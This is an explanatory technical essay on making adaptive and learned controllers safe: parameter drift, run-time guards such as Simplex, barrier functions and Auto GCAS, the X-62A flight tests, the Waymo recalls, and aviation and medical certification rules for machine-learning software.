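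By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive laws were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of stages of lag between its input and output. Real plants always have some fast dynamics that the model leaves out, so this assumption is never quite true.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens without it. They gave an adaptive controller designed for a plant with one stage of lag a plant that also had two fast, well-damped modes. The results depended on the command and on any disturbance in the measured output:

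| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillating at 16.1 radians per second | None | Unstable |
| Oscillating at 8 radians per second | None | No instability seen |
| Constant | Oscillating at 16.1 radians per second | Unstable |
| Constant | Oscillating at 8 radians per second | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
| Zero | Constant | Output settles for a long time, then becomes unstable |

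At 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles a second, the loop lags by half a cycle, so corrections meant to reduce the oscillation strengthen it. Meanwhile, the adaptation keeps raising the gain.

The last two rows have a different cause, parameter drift. Suppose the sensor on the earlier plant, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), reads 1 too high. The controller applies −K times the reading. At each step it also adds 0.01 times the square of the reading to K, because it treats any nonzero reading as a sign that the gain is too low. With K = 0.7, the reading settles at −0.4, so K keeps rising. No gain can bring the reading to zero, because the fault is in the sensor.

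If each measurement also arrives one step late, the loop becomes unstable once K passes 1, which takes about 320 steps. For most of that time, an observer would see only a steady output. A sensor error half as large would take four times as long to destabilise the loop. Rohrs and colleagues found the same relationship in their system, and warned that even a tiny disturbance would destabilise it if it lasted long enough.

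Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded that, without a remedy, the existing algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives to other methods of control". A journal published a later version of their paper in 1985, with a commentary by Karl Åström and an editor's note that the paper had "spurred much discussion" for years.

### Limiting what the controller can change

Several remedies restrict the adaptation. In the drifting example, they would work as follows:

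- **Dead zone.** The controller stops adapting when the reading is smaller than 0.5. The sensor error leaves a reading of 0.4, so K stays at 0.7.
- **Leakage.** At each step, the controller also moves K back towards 0.7 by 1% of the difference. The gain settles at about 0.81.
- **Projection.** The controller never lets K go above a fixed limit, such as 0.9.

Each remedy makes the controller less adaptive. A dead zone filters out small errors that may be real, and leakage pulls the gain away from a value that may be right. If the plant's coefficient rises from 1.2 to 1.9, the loop needs a gain above 0.9, which the projection limit prevents. To choose a better limit, an engineer needs to know how far the plant could change and how much delay it has, and designing a fixed controller requires much the same knowledge.

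With such a limit, however, engineers can prove much more. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose full state the controller can measure. Their result also removes a restriction on the plant's starting state that earlier proofs needed. Another method, L1 adaptive control, lets the controller's estimates change quickly but filters its commands so rapid changes don't reach the actuators. Hovakimyan describes the aim as separating adaptation from robustness.

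NASA's Space Launch System uses ideas from the X-15. Its adaptive gain has set limits, so engineers could check the rocket's stability by holding the gain at different values, by applying Lyapunov methods, and by running simulations with unusually large modelling errors.

### Neural networks that learn in flight

In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a much more flexible adaptive component, a neural network that added corrections to a conventional controller. The network's weights changed in flight in response to differences between the aircraft's motion and that of a reference model. The aim was to keep a damaged aircraft controllable without designing for each kind of damage beforehand.

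In one set of tests, software froze one horizontal tail surface to simulate a failure. Adaptation generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, but it also made the aircraft prone to rolling oscillations that the pilot's corrections made worse.

In another set, software made the aircraft less stable in pitch. With the network on, the aircraft had better stability margins and followed its reference model more closely. However, the network's weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred, so a margin measured at one moment might not have held a few minutes later.

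These flights are good evidence that a network can help after a sudden failure, but they tested only a few simulated failures on one heavily instrumented aircraft. An airline would need evidence about every failure the network might have to handle and every set of weights it might learn, including those learned from a faulty sensor.

### Information that arrives too late

A controller that learns from experience may be unable to safely get the experience it needs. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, July 2026) proves a limit on what such a controller can achieve.

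In one of the paper's examples, a controller runs a machine that may be healthy or worn. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chooses a command u between 0 and 1 and earns u points. In one version, a healthy machine can run at full power forever, but a worn one has a total heat allowance of 2 and uses u² of it each round. A sensor reads u on average if the machine is worn and zero if it is healthy, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The controller must keep the probability of overheating below one in a million whichever machine it has.

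A controller correctly informed that the machine was healthy would score 1,000 points. One that always protected the machine as if it were worn could score only about 45, so this information adds about 955 points.

Saligrama uses "commitment" to mean the first action after which a worn machine could no longer stay safe. Here it is the command that takes the running total of u² above 2. The evidence justifying this command must be available before the controller issues it, because the sensor reading that the command produces comes too late.

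The paper measures evidence by KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much better one hypothesis explains the readings than the other. Each round provides u²/2 units of evidence, so the controller can collect at most 1 unit before commitment. It needs about 14 units to commit reliably with a one-in-a-million error rate. Smaller test commands don't help, because they reduce the heat and the evidence in the same proportion.

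The theorem covers any controller that is safe under both possibilities. In its simpler form, it says that

expected loss ≥ G(½e^(−I) − α) − ζ

G is the value that only commitment can provide, here 955 points. I is the most evidence the controller can collect before commitment, and α is the highest probability of commitment that the safety limit allows if the machine is worn. ζ is a small correction for runs that break the safety limit. With I = 1, the controller loses at least 18% of G. The exact form of the theorem gives a loss of about 90%, because the controller can commit in fewer than one run in ten. Running the machine for longer doesn't help, since waiting produces no more evidence.

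The theorem applies even if the plant is nonlinear or the noise is non-Gaussian, but the safety guarantee must hold for every model that was plausible at the start. Engineers also have to work out G, I and α for their own system. The theorem may not cover a guarantee that allows a certain total number of violations, because the controller can then use some of those violations to learn.

Overcoming the limit requires changing the machine rather than the learning algorithm. With a sensor that directly measures the remaining heat allowance, the controller could repeatedly measure the lasting difference left by a single test. Or, if the machine regained 0.1 units of its allowance per round, the controller could collect enough evidence in about 260 rounds on average.

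### Learning from safe stops

Some actions are both safe and informative. Saligrama's example is a vehicle that repeatedly approaches a wall and whose braking strength is unknown. Each time, it starts at a chosen speed, brakes fully from a fixed distance and takes a noisy measurement of its deceleration. Each safe stop adds evidence about the brakes, so the vehicle can approach at gradually higher speeds.

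However, the vehicle can't simply use its average measurement. The average is too high half the time, and the vehicle then goes too fast to stop in time. More measurements make the overshoot smaller but no less likely. A vehicle that used the average would have an 82% chance of at least one overshoot by its 11th approach.

Saligrama's controller instead uses the lower end of a confidence range that stays valid however many measurements the controller takes. Over T approaches, the probability of any overshoot is at most 1/T². Compared with a controller given its true braking performance, the total speed it gives up grows in proportion to √(T log T), so the average loss per approach shrinks towards zero.

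This proof assumes that the braking strength never changes, that the vehicle returns to the same starting point, and that the only unknown is a single number for which we know whether a high or low estimate is more cautious. The braking car on a public road does not reliably meet any of these conditions. Ten stops on dry roads show that its brakes work, but they can't be used to predict that the next road is wet. On a wet road that limits braking to 3 m/s², the car can no longer stop in time once it holds speed at 20 m/s with less than 76.7 m left, and holding speed gives it no information about grip.

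### Editing a rule and retraining one

Developers can avoid dangerous trial and error in service by updating a rule offline, but they still have to find out what the update changed. This can be easy for a written rule. For example, changing v²/12 to v²/8 in the designed braking rule adapts it to a road that allows a deceleration of 4 m/s². An engineer can calculate the new threshold at every speed and see that the car now always brakes earlier.

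Retraining can change a rule's behaviour in places that the new data don't cover. The learned braking rule from the section on failures used the line d = 3v − 16.7, which was safe between 10 and 20 m/s but dangerous at 40 m/s. Suppose developers retrain it on data from 20 to 40 m/s and get d = 5.5v − 66.7. The new line fixes the known fault, since it is right at 20 and 40 m/s and cautious in between. But at 12 m/s, where the old rule was safe, the new threshold is below zero, so the car never brakes.

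A real network is more flexible than a straight line, so the damage would probably be less extreme. Developers also mix old data with the new and rerun old tests. But the same weights affect the output in many situations, so nobody can tell from the list of changed weights which situations to retest. A verification tool can repeat the proof for a network as small as the braking rule, but developers of a camera network have to rely mainly on tests.

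Written rules can also have hidden connections. When engineers corrected one part of TCAS, they found unexpected effects elsewhere. An edit's effects are easy to trace only if the program is simple or well divided into parts.

### Waymo's school-bus and flooded-road recalls

Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove past it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

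Waymo said it had installed a software fix on all affected cars by mid-November 2025, and it formally recalled more than 3,000 of them in December. In November 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. The agency said that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

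The later incidents show that the fix did not eliminate the problem. Determining whether it made violations rarer would require knowing how many school buses the cars met before and after the update. The regulator is still investigating the causes, and neither report identifies whether the fault lies in a learned component, a written rule or the way they work together.

A second recall, in 2026, involved flooded roads. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the cars might detect standing water on faster roads and slow down without stopping. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Here too, the report doesn't identify which part of the software was at fault.

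Waymo's first response was to tighten its weather restrictions and change its maps on the day of the incident. Narrowing the operating conditions in this way can reduce the risk before anyone has corrected the car's driving. But the cars can then serve fewer places or have to stop running in bad weather, and the restrictions work only if the weather data and maps identify the flooded roads in time.

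### Approving medical updates in advance

Medical device manufacturers in the United States may need a new regulatory review before they make a significant change to a device, which can be slow for software they want to retrain regularly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes when the agency first reviews the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

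A plan for AI software describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a plan for software that looks for tumours in scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set. The plan could not allow the manufacturer to repurpose the software to diagnose a different disease, because the device has to stay within its intended use.

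In 2020, the FDA authorised an early example of such a plan for Caption Guidance, software that helps people take ultrasound images of the heart. Congress gave the agency explicit authority over these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI software two years later. The guidance covers both changes that software makes automatically and changes that people install, so in principle a plan could cover a device that keeps learning.

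A plan can let a harmful update through if its tests are poorly chosen. If the tumour software found 2% more tumours overall but began to miss a rare type, the update would still pass a test of the overall detection rate. Comparing each version only with the last can also hide a gradual decline. If each version may be one percentage point worse than the one before, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 95% to 85%. A fixed minimum rate would prevent this.

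A similar plan for the learned braking rule could require a verifier to prove that each new version brakes early enough at every speed from 10 to 20 m/s. The faulty retrained line would fail that check before it reached a car.

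## Guarding a learned controller with a verified one

A verifier can screen updates to a small braking network, but not yet to one that uses camera images. Engineers can instead leave the camera-based network unproved and use a run-time guard to check each of its actions while the car drives. A run-time guard is a simple verified monitor that overrides another controller when the plant nears the edge of the safe set.

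### The Simplex design

The best-known guard design, Simplex, began as a way to install software upgrades safely. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a better process that needed only simple changes to the control logic. The line manager refused to make the changes because the technician who wrote the program had left and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production. Voting among redundant computers doesn't solve this problem. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote the upgraded ones. If they upgrade a majority, a bug in the new version brings down the system.

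Under Simplex, the new software runs the plant while a trusted safety controller stands by. Sha and colleagues demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over without constant correction. Audience members could insert any bug into the running control program without making the control worse than before.

A learned controller can take the place of the untested upgrade. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on guards, set out what happens at each step:

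1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The guard uses a model of the plant to calculate the state that this action would lead to.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a fallback controller acts instead.

For the braking car, the safe set is the one from the earlier proof, d ≥ v²/12, and the fallback is to brake. At 20 m/s, the learned controller chooses the action when the gap is at least 43.3 m, and the proved rule brakes when the gap is smaller. This guard would have corrected both of the learned rules that failed earlier. It brakes below 153.3 m at 40 m/s, where one rule braked far too late, and below 18 m at 12 m/s, where the other never braked. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

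A common version of this design simulates the learned controller for a short time and switches to the fallback if the simulation ends in a collision. This is unsafe because the fallback may by then be unable to prevent the collision, as Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle at a constant 20 m/s and the simulation covers 1 s. The car passes the check at 30 m, because it would still be 10 m from the obstacle after 1 s. It fails the check at 20 m, brakes, and hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s. The guard has to check whether the fallback could still prevent a collision after the learned controller's next action.

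Even a correct guard can intervene when it doesn't need to. If its only fallback is braking, it will stop the car even when the learned controller was about to steer safely around an obstacle. Miller and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the switch between the two controllers. This let the untrusted controller act more often in most of their simulated scenarios, but the learned switch itself then has to be checked.

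A guard that allows for a wet road also restricts the learned controller unnecessarily on a dry one. On a wet road the car can slow at only 3 m/s², so the guard takes over below 76.7 m instead of 43.3 m. On a dry road, it therefore overrides the learned controller for an extra 33.3 m, however well the controller drives and even if it can recognise dry asphalt.

### Correcting an action as little as possible

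Switching straight to full braking is unpleasant for passengers and wears out parts. A guard that hands back control as soon as the plant is safe may also switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chatter. A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. It is a function h of the state that is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it, and every action has to satisfy

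h(next state) − h(current state) ≥ −α(h(current state))

Here α is a function of the safety margin h that is zero when h is zero, increases with h and never exceeds h. The margin can therefore shrink quickly while it is large but can't shrink at all once it reaches zero. Among the actions that meet this condition, the guard selects the one closest to the learned controller's output.

Suppose the braking car can choose any deceleration up to 6 m/s² and can release its brakes again. Its margin is h = d − v²/12, the distance that would be left over after a full stop. Let α be half of h, so the margin may lose at most half its value in one step. If the learned controller always proposes holding speed at 20 m/s, the guards command these decelerations:

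| Gap | Margin h | Switching guard | Barrier guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | 0 | 0 |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | 0 | 0.9 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | 6 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

The barrier guard starts earlier, at 53.3 m, but brakes more gently. With α equal to h, it would start at 43.3 m, like the switch, and command only 1.9 m/s² at 40 m. That would use up the whole margin, so it would have to brake fully from the next step on.

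The hard part is finding h. For a car on a straight road, it takes one line of algebra, but for most nonlinear plants nobody has a formula. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible safe set on a grid of states, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid values per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Engineers can find barrier functions in other ways that take less computation, but as Schoellig and colleagues note, these functions generally cover only part of the largest safe set, so the guard intervenes more than it has to.

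### Predictive safety filters and shielding

A predictive safety filter avoids computing a large safe set in advance. Like model predictive control, it plans ahead at each step and requires every plan to end somewhere safe. But it looks for the valid plan whose first action is closest to the one the learned controller proposes. If a valid plan can start with the proposed action, the filter lets that action through unchanged.

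This moves the work from the design stage to the car's computer. For a linear plant with linear limits, finding each plan means solving a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Finding a plan for a nonlinear plant is much harder. If the planner fails to find one, the car can follow the last plan that passed the check. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the planner can therefore be an unverified program, even a neural network, as long as a verified monitor checks every plan it produces.

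Shielding guards a reinforcement learning policy, often while it is still training. One form that needs little computation simulates a single fixed fallback from the state that the proposed action would lead to. If the fallback fails in that simulation, the shield rejects the action and applies the fallback from the current state. This lets a robot practise on real hardware without wrecking it, which a penalty for crashing cannot ensure.

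A shield can also keep a learned controller from learning to avoid danger. If the braking car's controller proposes holding speed at 40 m, the shield brakes, and the controller gets the same score as if it had proposed braking. Training on that score doesn't teach the controller to prefer braking, so the car may hit the obstacle if somebody later removes the shield. Developers could add a small penalty for each override, but Hobbs and colleagues describe the best way to use guards in training as an open research question.

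### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the clearest record of saving lives of any such guard, though it is used with human pilots. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g. If that path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

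In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, Auto GCAS, with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying into the ground and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. Air Combat Command reports that in tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. By the 3/λ rule, this supports a failure rate below about one in 560 if the tests were independent and resembled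 real emergencies.

Preventing collisions was only the third priority in the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study of what counts as a nuisance, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the system should wait until it had less than 1.5 s left to begin its own manoeuvre and still clear the ground. For low flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection.

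Auto GCAS switches to one fixed manoeuvre, although a minimal correction would disturb the flight less. The fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify, runs on older computers and matches what pilots learn in training, which helped them trust it. Minimal correction seems more useful when a controller must operate near its limits for long periods.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and let experimental software fly it. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights by learned agents in December 2022. A programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, carried out 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024). Some were mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human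 pilot.

The X-62A keeps experiments inside a smaller flight envelope than the F-16's. If an experiment crosses a limit of that envelope, a safety trip disconnects the experimental software and restores normal F-16 handling. A safety pilot on board can also disconnect it. One official credited the trip system with letting engineers revise an agent and fly it again within hours, which is the kind of rapid upgrade Simplex was meant to allow.

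Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 mph and that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the agent during the dogfights. Kohler does not say how often the automatic protections tripped. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. The flights are good evidence that layers of protection let people test learned pilots safely, but weak evidence about the agents themselves. Even if all 21 had been dogfights with identical software, they would show only that a pilot needs to step in on fewer than about one flight in seven.

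The same aircraft has since carried a barrier-function guard, this time with a human pilot in control. The guard, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), simulates a backup manoeuvre from the current state and finds the smallest safety margin along its path. As that margin shrinks, the guard blends the pilot's command with the backup's. The blend ranges from zero, where the pilot has full control, to one, where the backup does. In the braking car, an equal blend of holding speed and full braking would give a deceleration of 3 m/s². Blending avoids sudden switching and the heavy calculations that minimal correction needs on an aircraft with many state variables.

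In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the guard kept the aircraft within limits on g-force and altitude and inside a virtual boundary (a geofence), even when the pilot tried to break these limits. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first barrier-function controller used on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

In published tests, barrier-function guards have been put around learned pilots in simulation and on smaller machines. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) simulates the X-62A flown by a network trained with reinforcement learning. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues used drones in place of spacecraft. Learned networks steered the drones through an inspection task while a guard limited their positions and velocities. Miller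 and colleagues also cite guards for spacecraft docking and for aircraft that taxi using learned components.

### Barriers that learn the plant model

A guard designed for the worst road conditions keeps the learned controller from using much of its ability, so some researchers let the guard's own model adapt. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) combines a known model of a drone with a small network that learns what the known model leaves out, such as wind. The system retrains this network twice a second. Ten times a second, it checks the network's recent prediction errors, giving more weight to newer ones, to bound how wrong the learned model is likely to be. A barrier function then corrects the drone's commands 100 times a second, assuming the worst error within that bound.

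The guard takes over earlier when the error bound is wide, and later as the predictions improve. In the braking-car example, a guard that estimated braking at 6 m/s² with a possible error of 3 m/s² would plan for 3 m/s² and take over at distances below 76.7 m. If data from recent stops narrowed the error to 1 m/s², it would plan for 5 m/s² and take over below 50 m.

Pan and colleagues flew a 38 g drone in a figure of eight around two obstacles, in a wind of 7.6 m/s. Their guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that the plant's behaviour and motion change smoothly. At a confidence level of 95%, for example, the error bound could be wrong in up to one step in 20. A wrong bound need not cause a crash, but this guarantee is much weaker than a limit of one failure in a billion hours. A car that drives from dry asphalt onto ice would probably break the smoothness assumption, and its guard would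 still rely on errors measured on asphalt.

### Does a guard remove the need to verify the learned part?

Hobbs and colleagues define an assured guard as one that keeps the system safe for all time, whatever the main controller proposes. Checking the guard also gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex. This is a strong theoretical argument for guards, but it depends on several conditions.

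The guard's guarantee holds only if the plant behaves as the guard's model predicts. A guard designed for a dry road fails on a wet one, as the proved rule did, even though the guard's code is correct.

The sensors also have to work. If an F-16's inertial navigation failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore monitors its inputs and does not act when a supporting component has failed, which leaves the pilot without protection. Air France 447 lost its stall protection in a similar way.

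A guard that gets its measurements from a camera and a learned perception network inherits the network's errors. Suppose the network overestimates every gap by 10 m. When the car is 40 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, the guard receives a gap of 50 m and lets the car hold its speed. The guard brakes at the next step, when the true gap is 30 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. If the network misses the obstacle, the guard never brakes. A separate radar or laser sensor would help, but then the guard's safety depends on how reliably that sensor detects obstacles. The perception network therefore still has to be verified unless the guard can work without it.

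A safe action also has to exist. Braking is safe for the example car because nothing is behind it. On a motorway at 20 m/s, a driver who follows 20 m behind and takes 1.5 s to react would hit the braking car at a relative speed of 9 m/s, even if both cars brake equally hard. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback might be to circle in clear airspace. A spacecraft's might be to coast in an orbit that stays clear of its target. These fallbacks are safe only while the airspace stays clear and the orbit stays undisturbed.

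Several guards can also require different actions. A system that handles the most urgent danger first might pull an aircraft up to avoid the ground and carry it across a geofence. A combined guard could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to build and takes longer.

Engineers can make these conditions easier to meet by restricting where and when the system operates. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analysed the hazards of a proposed test in which a neural network would fly in formation with a crewed aircraft. A guard, backed by safety trips and a safety pilot, would prevent collisions. The plan also assumed daylight, clear weather, no nearby traffic except a photo aircraft, and a lead aircraft flying a manoeuvre agreed in advance, but an airline could not count on most of these circumstances.

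A guarded system can be safe without being useful. If the learned controller always proposes holding speed, the guard will still stop the car short of every obstacle, but the guard is then making all the braking decisions. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues warn in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021) that the main controller and the fallback can also interfere with each other and keep a vehicle from reaching its goal. This concern led their team at Johns Hopkins University to work on verifying the networks directly.

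The system's safety also depends on how often the learned controller needs the guard. Suppose the guard fails at random, once in 10,000 interventions. If the learned controller needs it once an hour, the system fails about once in 10,000 hours. To reach one failure in a billion hours, the learned controller must need the guard no more than once in 100,000 hours. By the 3/λ rule, showing this takes about 300,000 hours of operation without an intervention. A fleet could feasibly run that many hours, but testing the whole system directly would take 3 billion. The smaller figure is valid only if the situations that the learned controller handles badly don't also make the guard more likely to fail.

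## What certification standards require of each kind of rule

Certification standards require evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and checked software, rather than 3 billion hours of testing, which nobody could carry out on an airliner's software. They require more evidence when a failure could do more harm. The main standards are DO-178C for aircraft software, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in industry.

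### Requirements, tracing and test coverage

Engineers first decide how critical the software is. DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need SIL 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls SIL 4. ISO 26262 grades hazards from A to D by how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid harm.

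At the stricter levels, engineers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. If no test reaches some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something no requirement calls for.

DO-178C scales this measurement, called structural coverage, to the severity of a failure. Suppose a program brakes if the gap is too short and the sensor is working, or if the driver presses the pedal. This is one decision with three conditions:

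| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests have to cover | Fewest tests for this decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition changing the outcome by itself | 4 |
| B | Hazardous | Both outcomes of each decision | 2 |
| C | Major | Every statement | 1 |
| D | Minor | No coverage requirement | None |

DO-178C relies on careful, documented work to leave few errors in the code. It doesn't assign a failure rate to software, and meeting Level A doesn't establish one.

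### Why a network passes these checks so easily

The braking network with 65 weights needs only a few lines of code, with a single decision at the end. One test in which the car brakes and one in which it holds speed would achieve full coverage at Level A, whatever the weights are. The faulty retrained rule, which never brakes at 12 m/s, would pass two such tests at 20 m/s, because at that speed it correctly brakes when the gap is 40 m and holds speed when the gap is 60 m.

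Tracing doesn't help much either. An engineer can trace the code to a requirement to run the network, but can't trace the weights that determine the car's behaviour to a requirement. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), acknowledges that breaking requirements down into smaller ones may not fully describe how a learned system behaves. A study of AI published by the UK nuclear regulator, ONR, describes the same problem as a "lack of traceability of design intent".

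For conventional software, this kind of evidence substitutes for the billions of hours of testing that nobody can do. Much of that evidence is unavailable for a learned rule, which is no easier to test.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains little about AI. Its table of software techniques lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. The entry covers only that use, and a manufacturer can depart from it with a documented justification, so it is not a ban on machine learning. It is unclear whether the standard's revision will change the entry. A separate technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), classifies AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it, could cover it with extra measures, or cannot cover it even with them.

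### EASA's requirements for data and training

The conventional development process is often drawn as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) explains that EASA's version is a W because it adds phases for training a model and verifying what it has learned.

The manufacturer must first define the conditions in which the system will operate. For the braking network, these might be speeds of 10 to 20 m/s on dry roads. The training and test data must represent those conditions, and the manufacturer must keep the two sets independent and record where the data came from. Once the system is in service, the manufacturer must monitor it for any decline in performance.

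EASA also wants a bound on how often the model will be wrong on new inputs, known as a generalisation bound. If a network makes no errors in 10,000 independent test situations, the 3/λ rule puts its error rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. If the developers had trained 1,000 networks and used those same situations to choose the best one, they could claim only an error rate below about 0.1%, because with more candidates there is a greater chance that a bad network will make no errors by luck. This is one reason to keep a separate test set that plays no part in choosing the network.

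Even the stronger bound is far from one failure in a billion hours, and it applies only if the test situations resemble those in service. EASA therefore proposes to limit how critical a learned system's function can be at first. The agency also says, in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, that it will not permit learning during operation in certified environments. Developers would have to retrain the model offline and put each update through a controlled process.

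### EASA's levels and timetable

EASA classifies AI systems by how they share work with people:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

People can override a Level 3A system but not a Level 3B system. EASA uses safety impact as a separate criterion because the levels don't measure how much harm a failure could do. Even a Level 1 system could contribute to a crash if it gives a pilot bad advice at a critical moment.

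EASA published its first rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general requirements for systems at Levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace, will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the rulemaking task, lists 17 sets of regulations to amend and bases the work on the agency's second concept paper, from 2024.

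On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft of its third concept paper, which is guidance and not yet law. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules or knowledge) and Level 3 systems (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. The rule proposal builds on the second paper, which did not cover reinforcement learning, so a policy trained with reinforcement learning is covered by draft guidance but apparently not by a proposed rule.

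The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft has also taken longer than planned. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing it, aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), released that month, still listed it as under development. A separate study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, according to EUROCAE.

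The wait for highly automated systems may be much longer. A flight school's head of training told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals for Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, and Level 3B approvals in 2050. AI has advanced quickly enough that forecasts so far ahead deserve little weight.

### A network with a table of its own mistakes

Conventional requirements can still work for a learned rule if engineers already have the right answer for every input. Christensen and colleagues use this approach, called a safety net, for simplified versions of the ACAS X collision avoidance tables. They train a network to imitate a table, compare the two at every entry, and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system first looks up the situation in this small table of exceptions and uses the network only if it finds no match.

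For example, if the original table has a million entries and the network gets 97% of them right, the system stores the other 30,000 as exceptions. The combined system then matches the table at every entry. Because the table is the specification, comparing the system against it checks every requirement, and a less accurate network only makes the list of exceptions longer.

In Christensen and colleagues' best designs, the network reproduced at least 97% of the table. The combined system was nearly 1,000 times smaller than the table for horizontal advisories and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. The full ACAS X state spaces are up to 10,000 times larger than these simplified ones, so the savings may not apply to them.

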